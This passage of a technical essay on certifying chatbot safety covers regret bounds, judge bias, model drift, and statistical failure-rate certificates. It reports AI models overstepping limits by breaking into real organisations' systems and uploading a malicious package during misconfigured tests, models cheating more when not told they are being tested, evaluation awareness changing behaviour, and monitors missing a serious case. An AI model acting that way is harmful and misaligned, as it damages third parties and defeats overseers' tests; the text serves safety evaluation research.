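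*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives a second method, which uses a high-ranking norm instead of the average. In the experiments, the method draws 1,000 random functions that fit the data, sorts them by norm and takes roughly the 80th largest. With 99% confidence, the probability that this value is at least the true norm is at least 90%. In a trial on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the method underestimated the norms of two.

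This result requires the true norm to be a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the computer's random functions. The paper states that this "implies a sampling oracle", meaning access to whatever process produced the real function. The assumption was nearly true in the trial because the researchers built the 200 test functions in a similar way to the computer's. A chatbot's severity score comes from training on text, and there is no reason to expect it to be as rough as a random sum of kernel functions.

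The same paper reduces the estimates by calculating separate norms for small cubes around the tested points. This works well for safe optimisation, which never has to enter the dangerous regions where the authors expect the function to be roughest. It is less useful to a tester who wants to show that a whole domain is free of failures, because the failures are in those regions. The largest problem in the experiments was a simulated four-legged robot with eight adjustable parameters.

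Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, use a theorem about how fast the rising number approaches its limit. They measure the function on finer and finer grids and fit the curve $c - c'h^{\beta}$ to the squared norms, where $h$ is the largest gap in the grid. The fitted $c$ estimates the squared norm at a gap of zero. They tested a variant that aims for an upper bound on 16 one-dimensional cases with a known finite norm. It came out at or above the true value in 15 and fell short by about 0.002% in the other.

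These estimates are very accurate, but the method needs noiseless scores, a kernel of limited smoothness such as Matérn, and a function somewhat smoother than that kernel requires. Wenzel and colleagues call the step from the theorem to a finite number of measurements partly heuristic, and the method would miss a peak narrow enough to fit between grid points. It also needs very dense grids. The experiments, including one on a controller for a chemical reactor, used up to 513 points in one dimension and 81 × 81 in two. A grid with 81 points per side in ten dimensions would have about $10^{19}$ points. With a fixed pool of messages, the grid can be no finer than the pool itself.

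### Enlarging B as the search goes on

An algorithm can avoid estimating $B$ by starting with a small value and raising it steadily, so that it eventually exceeds any finite norm. Shortening the kernel's length scale has a similar effect, because it lets functions with the same norm change more steeply. With a squared exponential kernel, halving the length scale lowers a kernel value of 0.99 between two prompts to about 0.96. If the prompts score 0 and 1, the required $B$ falls from 7.1 to 3.6.

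*Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Gaussian Process Hyper-Parameters* (Wang and de Freitas, 2014) proved an early regret bound for a search that can be run without knowing $B$, but the tester has to supply a lower limit on the length scale. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2019) removed that requirement. Its algorithm shortens the length scale and raises $B$ slowly enough that the average regret still goes to zero. But it never stops making these changes, and eventually explores far more than it needs to.

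The algorithm in *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne, 2024) keeps longer length scales as candidates while adding shorter ones over time. Before each test, it picks the candidate with the lowest theoretical regret bound, given how often the search has already used that candidate, so it tries short length scales only occasionally. If one candidate leads to clearly better scores than another, the algorithm drops the worse one. An extended version also keeps a list of values for $B$.

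This greatly reduces the penalty for not knowing the length scale. Suppose the shortest length scale shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of tests. After 10,000 tests in five dimensions, the 2019 algorithm's regret bound is about $10^{10}$ times that of a search with the ideal length scale, ignoring constants, while the 2024 algorithm's is about 23 times. Ziomek and colleagues tested the 2024 algorithm on problems with up to five dimensions. On two materials-design problems, the usual method, which fits the length scale to the results, got stuck at a poor solution, while theirs kept improving.

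Some loss is unavoidable. Liu and Singh (2023) proved in *Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits* that no algorithm can achieve the best possible regret for two different degrees of smoothness at once.

A tester using any of these algorithms cannot tell when the current $B$ and length scale have become adequate. The bound of Ziomek and colleagues allows for the largest possible shortfall on every test before the first adequate candidate joins the list. With the schedule above, that candidate joins after on the order of 100 tests if the right length scale is ten times shorter than the first guess, and 10,000 if it is 100 times shorter, and the tester does not know which case applies. The elimination step does not resolve this, because it drops a candidate only when another finds higher scores. If every candidate has missed a hidden failure, they all do about equally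 well and stay on the list.

The wait can also be very long. One term of the bound on average regret is proportional to $B\sqrt{\gamma_T/T}$, so $B$ has to grow more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ or the bound will never shrink. If the chatbot's developer lets $B$ grow like $T^{1/4}$, it is only 4.7 after 500 tests. For the pool with 100 isolated failures, $B$ has to reach 57, which takes more than ten million tests, about a hundred times the size of the pool. The regret guarantee holds throughout, because it describes the long run. But the developer wants to clear messages after 500 tests, so the band has to be valid by then.

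Practitioners commonly favour longer length scales instead. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* reports that this has worked well in experiments, and calls shortening the length scale during the search impractical in high dimensions. For a tester, as described earlier, longer length scales make the confidence band too narrow where the score changes steeply.

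## Whether the system tested is the system deployed

Even with a correct norm bound, a theorem describes only the function the tests measured. All the regret bounds above assume that this function stays fixed and that the noise averages to zero given the earlier tests. A deployed chatbot can depart from this because its replies are partly random, the judge may be biased, the provider updates the model, and a reply can depend on memory, on tools or on whether the conversation looks like a test. Some of these departures only increase the number of tests the search needs. With others, the theorem still holds, but for a different function from the one that matters to users.

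### Randomly sampled replies

Random replies fit the assumption if $f(x)$ is the average score over many replies. Version (b) of the GP-UCB theorem then covers them, with a noise size of $R = 0.5$. Version (a) does not cover them exactly, because it assumes normally distributed noise, which scores between 0 and 1 cannot have.

This requires extra replies. The developer needs at most 185 replies to estimate one message's average score to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, however the scores vary.

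Since an average can hide rare bad replies, the developer may prefer a different score, such as the worst of 100 replies. Each test then takes 100 replies. The message described earlier, with one very bad reply in fifty, now has an expected score of 0.88 instead of 0.12 and counts as a failure. The noise still averages to zero, so the theorem applies to the new score if that score also meets the norm bound.

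### A judge that errs in one direction

More replies do not remove a judge's bias. If the judge's average score for a message is $g(x) = f(x) + b(x)$, repeated tests give a better estimate of $g$, and the theorem bounds the maximum of $g$. A judge that scores every reply 0.1 too low does little harm, because the worst message stays the same and the developer can lower the threshold to 0.7. If the bias varies but never lowers a score by more than $b_{\max}$, then

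$$\max_{x} f(x) \le \max_{x} g(x) + b_{\max}.$$

Suppose a search has shown that no message in the pool has a judged score above 0.65. With $b_{\max} = 0.1$ the pool still contains no failures, but with $b_{\max} = 0.15$ the developer can no longer rule them out.

The judge's largest error, $b_{\max}$, may occur on the failures themselves. The search makes this problem worse because it moves towards messages with high judged scores, so it collects replies that the judge overrates and avoids failures that the judge underrates. A person who reads the flagged replies will notice the false alarms but will not see the missed failures.

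Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a check of whether the company's monitors would have caught Claude models that had broken into real computer systems during tests. One group of monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have missed the most serious case. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor judged on that basis that nobody was being harmed.

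Using several judges does not remove a bias they share. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge whether conversations came from tests or real use. All six rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The difference from the other models' conversations was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaging the six judges would not have removed it.

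A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct an estimated failure rate. Suppose the judge flags a share $\alpha_1$ of the true failures and clears a share $\alpha_0$ of the harmless replies. If the true failure rate is $p$, the judge flags a share

$$q = \alpha_1 p + (1-\alpha_0)(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q - (1-\alpha_0)}{\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1}.$$

With $\alpha_1 = 0.8$, $\alpha_0 = 0.98$ and 5% of replies flagged, the true rate is about 3.8%. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives this correction for a detector that reads a model's internal state, and the same algebra works for a judge. The correction requires randomly chosen inputs and doesn't identify which replies the judge got wrong, so it cannot correct a bound on the worst case.

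### Updates to the model

When a provider replaces the model behind a chatbot, $f$ changes, and the change can be large. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built after the break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Scores from the old model would have been badly wrong for the new one.

Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, extended the theory to functions that change gradually. After each test, a little of the old function gives way to a new random one:

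$$f_{t+1}(x) = \sqrt{1-\rho}\,f_t(x) + \sqrt{\rho}\,g_{t+1}(x).$$

Here $g_{t+1}$ is a fresh draw from the same Gaussian process, both functions are measured from the prior mean, and $\rho$ is the drift rate. The correlation between a message's score now and its score $j$ tests later is $(1-\rho)^{j/2}$. With $\rho = 0.01$, the correlation falls to 0.95 after 10 tests, 0.61 after 100 and 0.08 after 500.

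The search therefore has to discount old results. One algorithm in the paper, TV-GP-UCB, multiplies the kernel value between two tests by the correlation for the time between them. Another discards all its data at regular intervals and starts again. In an experiment with 46 temperature sensors in an office, the algorithms had to pick the warmest sensor every ten minutes. Ordinary GP-UCB, which never discounts old results, did well at first but later did barely better than random choice.

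Discounting makes it very hard to clear a pool. Suppose a noiseless test gives a message a score of 0.3, which is also the prior mean. The uncertainty at this message is zero right after the test, but grows back to $0.2\sqrt{1-(1-\rho)^j}$ after $j$ further tests. As calculated earlier, the developer can clear such a message only while its uncertainty is below about 0.07. At $\rho = 0.01$, the message stays cleared for 12 further tests. To keep the first message cleared while testing the other 99,999 one at a time, the developer would need a drift rate below about one in a million.

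Bogunovic and colleagues measure each test's regret as its shortfall from the maximum at that moment. They prove that for sufficiently smooth kernels, every algorithm has an expected cumulative regret of at least order $T\rho$ over $T$ tests, where $\rho$ is the drift rate. If the drift rate is constant, the average regret therefore never goes to zero. The proof relies on the chance that each change moves the maximum by an amount proportional to $\rho$. The bound holds even if the algorithm is given the whole score function after every test, because the next change is still unpredictable.

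For the squared exponential kernel, the average regret of TV-GP-UCB is at most of order $\rho^{1/6}$ in a long search, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (Mandl and Kekkonen, 2026) improves this to $\rho^{1/4}$ for the expected average regret. To halve the guaranteed regret, the system has to change 16 times more slowly under the new bound and 64 times more slowly under the old one. The developer needs to know the maximum of $f$ for the version in use now, and even a small average regret would not settle this, because it averages over all the versions during the search.

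The lower bound assumes the same amount of change between any two successive tests. *Time-varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Non-constant Evaluation Time* (2020) shows that regret can grow more slowly than $T$ when the time per test varies. The 2016 theorems also assume a known drift rate and a known kernel. In simulations, overestimating the drift rate made results only slightly worse, while assuming no drift gave the worst results. *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Unknown Prior* (2024) gives an algorithm that chooses between candidate priors, with a regret bound that grows with the square root of their number.

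Most model updates replace one version with another all at once, so gradual drift describes them poorly. Bogunovic and colleagues note that their approach suits steady change and suggest combining it with methods that detect sudden changes. A developer who controls the updates can more simply freeze a version, test it, and treat the next version as a new function. The original theorems then apply to each version separately, but every update requires new tests. The old results can still suggest which messages to try first. An outside tester who reaches the model over the internet, however, may not know when the provider has changed it.

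### Memory and tools

If a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, they can change how it replies to the same message. The developer can make $f$ a fixed function again by clearing the memory before every test, but the guarantee then covers only a chatbot with an empty memory.

Alternatively, the developer can make the memory part of the input and use a kernel that compares message-memory pairs. TV-GP-UCB treats time as an extra input in the same way. The theorem can cover memory this way, but the domain becomes much larger. With 1,000 possible memory states, the pool of 100,000 messages becomes 100 million pairs. If the input is instead a conversation of five messages from the original pool, there are $10^{25}$ possible conversations.

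A developer who does neither violates the assumption about noise. Each test leaves something in memory that can raise or lower later scores, so the errors no longer average to zero given the earlier tests.

Tools cause a similar problem, because web pages, files and other people's emails change without the tester's knowledge. A tester can run the system on frozen copies, but the guarantee then covers only those copies. Tests of systems with tools can also take far longer than a single chatbot reply. The runs in which Claude models broke into real systems lasted 10 to 34 hours each, so 500 runs of that length would total 5,000 to 17,000 hours.

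### Inputs that are rare in tests and common in use

A theorem about a pool of messages does not cover prompts outside it, and a test set that very rarely includes a kind of prompt is almost as bad. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow. A buyer in a snowy region will drive in those barely tested conditions almost every day.

Srivastava models this problem with a set of trigger inputs on which the system behaves differently. A test input is a trigger with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and a deployment input is a trigger with probability at least $\delta$, which may be much larger than $\varepsilon$. The average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs by $L$ between triggers and other inputs.

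Now take two chatbots, one safe and one that behaves identically except on triggers, where it is harmful. Their average harm in deployment differs by at least $\delta L$. A tester runs $m$ randomly chosen tests and then estimates the harm in deployment. With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, no test hits a trigger, and the results are the same for both chatbots. The tester can then only guess which one it is, and a wrong guess means an error of at least $\delta L/2$. Since a guess is wrong half the time, the expected error for at least one of the chatbots is at least

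$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m, \qquad \text{which is at least } \frac{5}{24}\,\delta L \text{ when } m\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{6}.$$

Suppose one test input in a million is a trigger, one deployment input in ten is a trigger, and $L = 0.8$. The unsafe chatbot's average harm is 0.08 higher than the safe one's. After 160,000 random tests, the expected error is at least 0.017, however the tester analyses the results.

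If each random test has probability $\varepsilon$ of hitting a trigger, a tester needs about $\ln(1/\eta)/\varepsilon$ tests to hit it with probability at least $1-\eta$. When $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, a 95% chance of hitting the trigger takes about three million tests.

Test search does not choose its inputs at random, so Srivastava proves a separate bound for adaptive testers. A random hash function scatters the triggers over the whole input space, so that each new input is a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the earlier results were. Any tester then has an expected error of at least

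$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1 - m\varepsilon)$$

in the worst case. This is a much weaker result, because it contains $\varepsilon$ in place of $\delta$. With the numbers above and 100,000 tests, it comes to about 0.0000002. Scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing, so missing them hardly affects an estimate of average harm. It does affect a claim about the worst case. In this construction, 100,000 adaptive tests have at least a 90% chance of missing every trigger, and the worst behaviour then remains unfound.

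Triggers can be common in deployment and still beyond an adaptive tester's reach only if the deployment side has information the tester lacks. Srivastava uses cryptography to construct such a case, in which only the holder of a secret key can produce triggers efficiently. The result depends on standard but unproven assumptions, and it fails if the tester can compute the function the model uses to detect a trigger.

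All three theorems concern systems built to be hard to test, and Srivastava says they do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. On BlenderBot-3B, for example, test search did far better than random sampling.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can tell testing from deployment without a secret key if tests look different from real use. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about whether each was a test. They measured accuracy as the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each scored highest among their company's models. Because the researchers asked directly, they treat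 these figures as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, provided the models answered honestly.

Researchers can also look inside a model for the distinction between testing and deployment. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that this distinction becomes clearer with size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found it in all six open models studied, but a judge saw no sign of it in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. The researchers had told the judge to choose the lower category when in doubt, so it probably missed some borderline cases. Even so, counting replies that mention testing will miss many cases in which a model internally represents the situation as a test. The same paper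 reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one leading model because its replies mentioned being tested so often.

Anthropic's investigators studied Claude Mythos 5.2 with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, they linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from the model's system card and criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of how behaviour changed as a result.

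Other experiments have measured such changes in both directions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because it comes from one environment and a couple of days' work.

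Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found the opposite pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting its performance in opposite directions. Test results can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) also reports that models may try harder to pass a test they recognise, or may comply more readily with harmful requests because the consequences don't seem real.

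A model's statements about being tested are a poor guide to these effects. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Knecht and colleagues found that such statements had little effect on the behaviour of reasoning models. A model can also behave differently in tests without writing anything about being tested. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to follow a harmless style rule more often in tests than in deployment. The difference in behaviour remained when they suppressed every statement about testing they could detect.

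For a regret bound, recognition of tests means that there are two score functions, $f_{\text{test}}$ and $f_{\text{use}}$. The tests may satisfy every assumption of the theorem, and the bound is then true of $f_{\text{test}}$. To transfer it to deployment, the developer needs a limit $\Delta$ on how much worse any message can score in use than in a test:

$$\max_{x} f_{\text{use}}(x) \le \max_{x} f_{\text{test}}(x) + \Delta.$$

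Engineers took the same step from the simulated Segway to the real one. The experiments above don't supply $\Delta$, because they measure average differences on particular tasks, while the limit has to hold for the message with the largest difference. More tests of the same kind don't supply it either, since they only improve the estimate of $f_{\text{test}}$.

Building tests from real conversations should make the two functions more alike. One method removes the end of a real conversation and has the tested model regenerate it. Li and colleagues found that after the model had regenerated the last nine messages, ratings of how test-like a conversation looked still depended on which model had written the original.

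### A test environment that differed from its specification

Across four incidents and seven runs, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations because testers had a wrong description of their own test. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but the environment, which an outside partner had built, was misconfigured and left the internet open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

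A search algorithm would have recorded these runs as closed-network results, although they took place on the open internet, and then used them to predict scores for other closed-network exercises. No theorem in this field protects against this error, because each one assumes that the tester knows which input produced which score.

The models also responded differently to the missing details. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the environment a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript with the evidence edited, clearer signs that the environment was real hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a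 real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

A correct specification would not have prevented all such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions.

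The misconfiguration was also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but missed a set of runs with internet access that contained the fourth. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

In the simulated exercise built afterwards, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to real systems. Before the incidents, its testing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. The company has since added one, and thinks other gaps probably remain.

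## Bounding the failure rate from random samples

A tester may be able to show that a chatbot rarely fails, even without proof that it never does, by counting the failures in a random sample of conversations. The result is a statistical certificate, which is an upper bound on the failure rate under the reference distribution that holds with a stated confidence.

### The zero-failure calculation

Suppose each conversation drawn from the reference distribution fails with probability $p$, whatever happens in the others. The chance that $n$ conversations all pass is $(1-p)^n$. It shrinks as $p$ grows, and it equals a small number $\alpha$ when the failure rate is

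$$\bar p = 1 - \alpha^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}.$$

If the true rate were above $\bar p$, the tester would have had less than an $\alpha$ chance of seeing no failures. A tester who sees none can therefore state with confidence $1-\alpha$ that the rate is at most $\bar p$. At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is about 3, so $\bar p$ is about $3/n$.

Say the developer of the example chatbot draws 3,000 conversations at random and none fails. The failure rate is then at most 0.1%. If users hold ten million conversations, that still allows 10,000 failures.

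Clopper and Pearson published the general method in 1934. When $k$ of the $n$ tests fail, the upper limit is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = \alpha.$$

One failure in 3,000 conversations raises the upper limit to 0.16%, and three raise it to 0.26%. Some papers, such as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), use a two-sided version that also gives a lower limit. This version replaces $\alpha$ with $\alpha/2$, so a run with no failures gives an upper limit of about $3.7/n$.

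When a sample is only just large enough to certify a target with no failures, a single failure misses the target. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, wanted to certify that a small model reads at least 99% of very long event logs without a mistake. The model read all 299 logs in the first sample correctly, which gave a lower confidence bound of 99.003% on its success rate. On a new machine with 299 new logs, it misread one, and the bound fell to 98.4%. Lee then planned a separate run of 473 logs, just enough to allow one failure, and the model met the target by reading 472 correctly.

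The table shows how many tests a developer needs at 95% confidence. The last column assumes that each test takes five seconds and that the tests run one after another.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests, if none fails | Tests, if one fails | Time, if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 4 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 475 years |

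Running 1,000 copies of the chatbot in parallel would cut 475 years to about six months. But the chatbot's true failure rate must also be well below the target for it to have a good chance of passing every test. If that rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the first target in the table, the chatbot still has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least one of 3,000 tests.

### What the bound assumes

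The tests have to be independent. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) certifies control software that can only be observed from outside, and it resets the simulator before every run, with a fresh starting state and fresh noise. For a chatbot, the developer would have to clear its memory between tests and avoid drawing many conversations from the same few users. If 3,000 conversations come from 100 users, and each user's conversations either all pass or all fail, the sample amounts to only 100 tests, so the limit is 3%.

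The reference distribution also has to match use, though a small mismatch does limited harm. If no kind of conversation is more than ten times as common in use as in the reference distribution, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the certified limit. In Srivastava's example, triggers were 100,000 times as common in deployment as in testing. Multiplying 0.1% by 100,000 gives 10,000%, which is no limit because a failure rate can't exceed 100%.

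Estimated failure rates can vary a lot even between two artificial prompt distributions. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce runaway replies of at least 20,000 tokens. For one Nvidia model, the estimate was 54.5% of prompts under one distribution and 0.9% under another. Neither figure estimates the rate for ordinary users, and Eshra and colleagues present such numbers as a way to compare models under the same conditions.

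A judge that misses failures makes the limit too low. If it catches only half of them, 3,000 conversations with no detected failures bound the true rate at 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The developer can bound the judge's miss rate in the same way. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does this for models that screen messages for attacks, by counting how many known attacks they miss. A judge that catches all of 300 known failures misses at most 1% of such failures, with 95% confidence.

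But those 300 failures have to be a random sample of the ones that occur in use. If fewer than one conversation in 1,000 fails, collecting 300 failures by random sampling takes more than 300,000 conversations. A person would have to read them all, because the judge cannot select its own test cases. In practice a developer would probably use failures from red teaming, which the judge may be better at recognising than failures that occur in use.

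The last assumption is that the system stays the same, so each new version of the chatbot needs a new certificate, just as it needs a new search.

In return, the bound requires no kernel, no limit on the RKHS norm and no severity score beyond pass or fail. It does not depend on the number of dimensions, so 3,000 tests give the same limit for a two-parameter controller and for a chatbot that accepts any text. It also holds when behaviour jumps suddenly. The 100 isolated failures in the earlier example make up 0.1% of the pool, so 3,000 random messages include at least one of them with 95% probability.

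The chatbot's randomness causes no difficulty if the tester takes one reply per conversation. A message that draws a bad reply once in fifty tries then contributes to the failure rate in proportion to how often it draws one, and the tester does not have to estimate the message's average score.

### Why searched tests do not count

A developer who has already run 500 searched tests can't add them to the 3,000 random ones in this calculation, which is valid only if every test has probability $p$ of failing. Searched tests fail at some other rate, which changes as the search goes on.

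When the search works well, that rate is higher than $p$, as it was for BlenderBot-3B. Adding those tests makes the chatbot look worse than it is in use. It is more dangerous to make the chatbot look better than it is. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's pool fails, and a poor kernel keeps the search on messages about football, none of which fail. After 3,000 such tests, the formula would give a limit of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. The developer should therefore report the two kinds of test separately.

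Eshra and colleagues point out that direct sampling produces too few rare failures to measure how probable they are. Importance sampling and sequential simulation can estimate that probability from tests that favour failures, but only if the method tracks how far it has departed from the reference distribution.

The same problem arises when a developer uses one sample both to improve a system and to certify it. If the developer fixes every failure in the sample and then reruns the sample, a clean result is weak evidence about new conversations. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* avoids this by using separate parts of the data to write candidate prompts, to certify and choose among them, and to run the final evaluation.

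The bound also needs a correction when the developer chooses among many candidates. If 20 versions of the chatbot all fail slightly more than once in 1,000 conversations, each has nearly a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure, and the chance that at least one does so is about 64%. A developer who releases whichever version passes therefore can't claim 95% confidence. Dividing $\alpha$ by 20 restores the 95% confidence but requires about 6,000 tests per version.

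### Certificates over distributions of prompts

Researchers have built certificates of this kind for language models by writing programs that generate random prompts. Eshra and colleagues cite two examples. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, by Isha Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), concerns models that treat people differently because of the group they belong to. A 2026 successor by Wang and colleagues certifies risks over whole conversations.

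*Lumos* (2025) shows how a tester can specify such distributions, with counterfactual bias as one example. In another, the program draws a drug at random from a medical database, then one disease the drug treats and one for which doctors should not prescribe it. The model is given the two diseases and must choose the drug from four options. The specifications use 200 or 1,000 samples and a Clopper–Pearson interval at 95% confidence. With no wrong answers, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.5% for 200 samples and 0.3% for 1,000.

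A third specification in Lumos tests whether a model reveals private information. It puts randomly assembled jailbreak text, meant to make the model ignore its rules, in front of requests based on the Enron emails, a public collection of company mail. Lumos passes each prompt to *BEAVER* (2025), which calculates guaranteed limits on how a model will respond to a single prompt. BEAVER may miss a risky prompt but never flags a safe one, so the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is also a lower limit on the true share of risky prompts.

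In BEAVER's own tests, at least 42% of the hostile prompts about privacy were risky for each of five models, with 95% confidence. For toxic language, the lower limits were between 83% and 90% for Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 14% for Qwen3-4B. Small samples are enough to establish, as these certificates do, that failures are common under attack. The percentages do not measure the failure rate in ordinary use, where hostile prompts are a small share of the traffic.

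A certificate can also cover just one prompt. Nazeri and colleagues sampled many replies to the same prompt and bounded the chance of a harmful one. With the temperature, which controls the model's randomness, set to 0.7, they saw no harmful replies, so the lower limit stayed at zero. At 1.0 they saw four, and the limits jumped each time one appeared. A certificate for one prompt at one setting therefore doesn't carry over to other settings and gives no information about other prompts.

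### Sampling from real conversations

Users' past requests are a good guide to their future ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI uses old conversations to estimate a new model's failure rates. The researchers draw real ChatGPT conversations at random, cut each one off after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model checks the reply for misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about a tool. After release, the researchers grade real traffic the same way to see how accurate the estimates were.

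The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their estimates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Across three releases, most estimates were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's older tests also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts.

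For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. Many rates had hardly changed, which favoured that assumption. Where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most errors of this size to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Sampling more simulated conversations would not have helped, because it would only have given a more precise estimate of the simulated rate.

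Tools are the hardest part to imitate. For coding agents, which read and change files, the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool calls. A model asked to pick the real run from a pair of real and simulated runs chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. When the simulating model lacked those aids, the figure was only 11.6%.

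The reference distribution still leaves out part of ChatGPT's use, because the main study excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study also regenerated only one reply per conversation, so it could not show how users would react to the new model. But a model asked to identify tests flagged simulated conversations about as rarely as real ones, which reduces the problem of models recognising tests.

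Outsiders cannot sample OpenAI's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. They were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more often.

Random samples can miss rare failures. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their automated audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they calculated with 95% confidence that the audit would catch every kind with a rate of at least 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. The audit found no new kinds. A kind of misbehaviour just below that rate could still occur about 280 times in ten million conversations.

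The zero-failure formula gives a limit of about 1 in 230,000 for a sample of the same size. The two limits differ because the formula applies to a failure the judge can already recognise, while the audit needs several examples to discover an unfamiliar one. For either task, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

OpenAI reports in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it now uses the method alongside red teaming and targeted tests. This combination makes sense because random samples are least likely to catch rare failures.

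### Extrapolating to rarer failures

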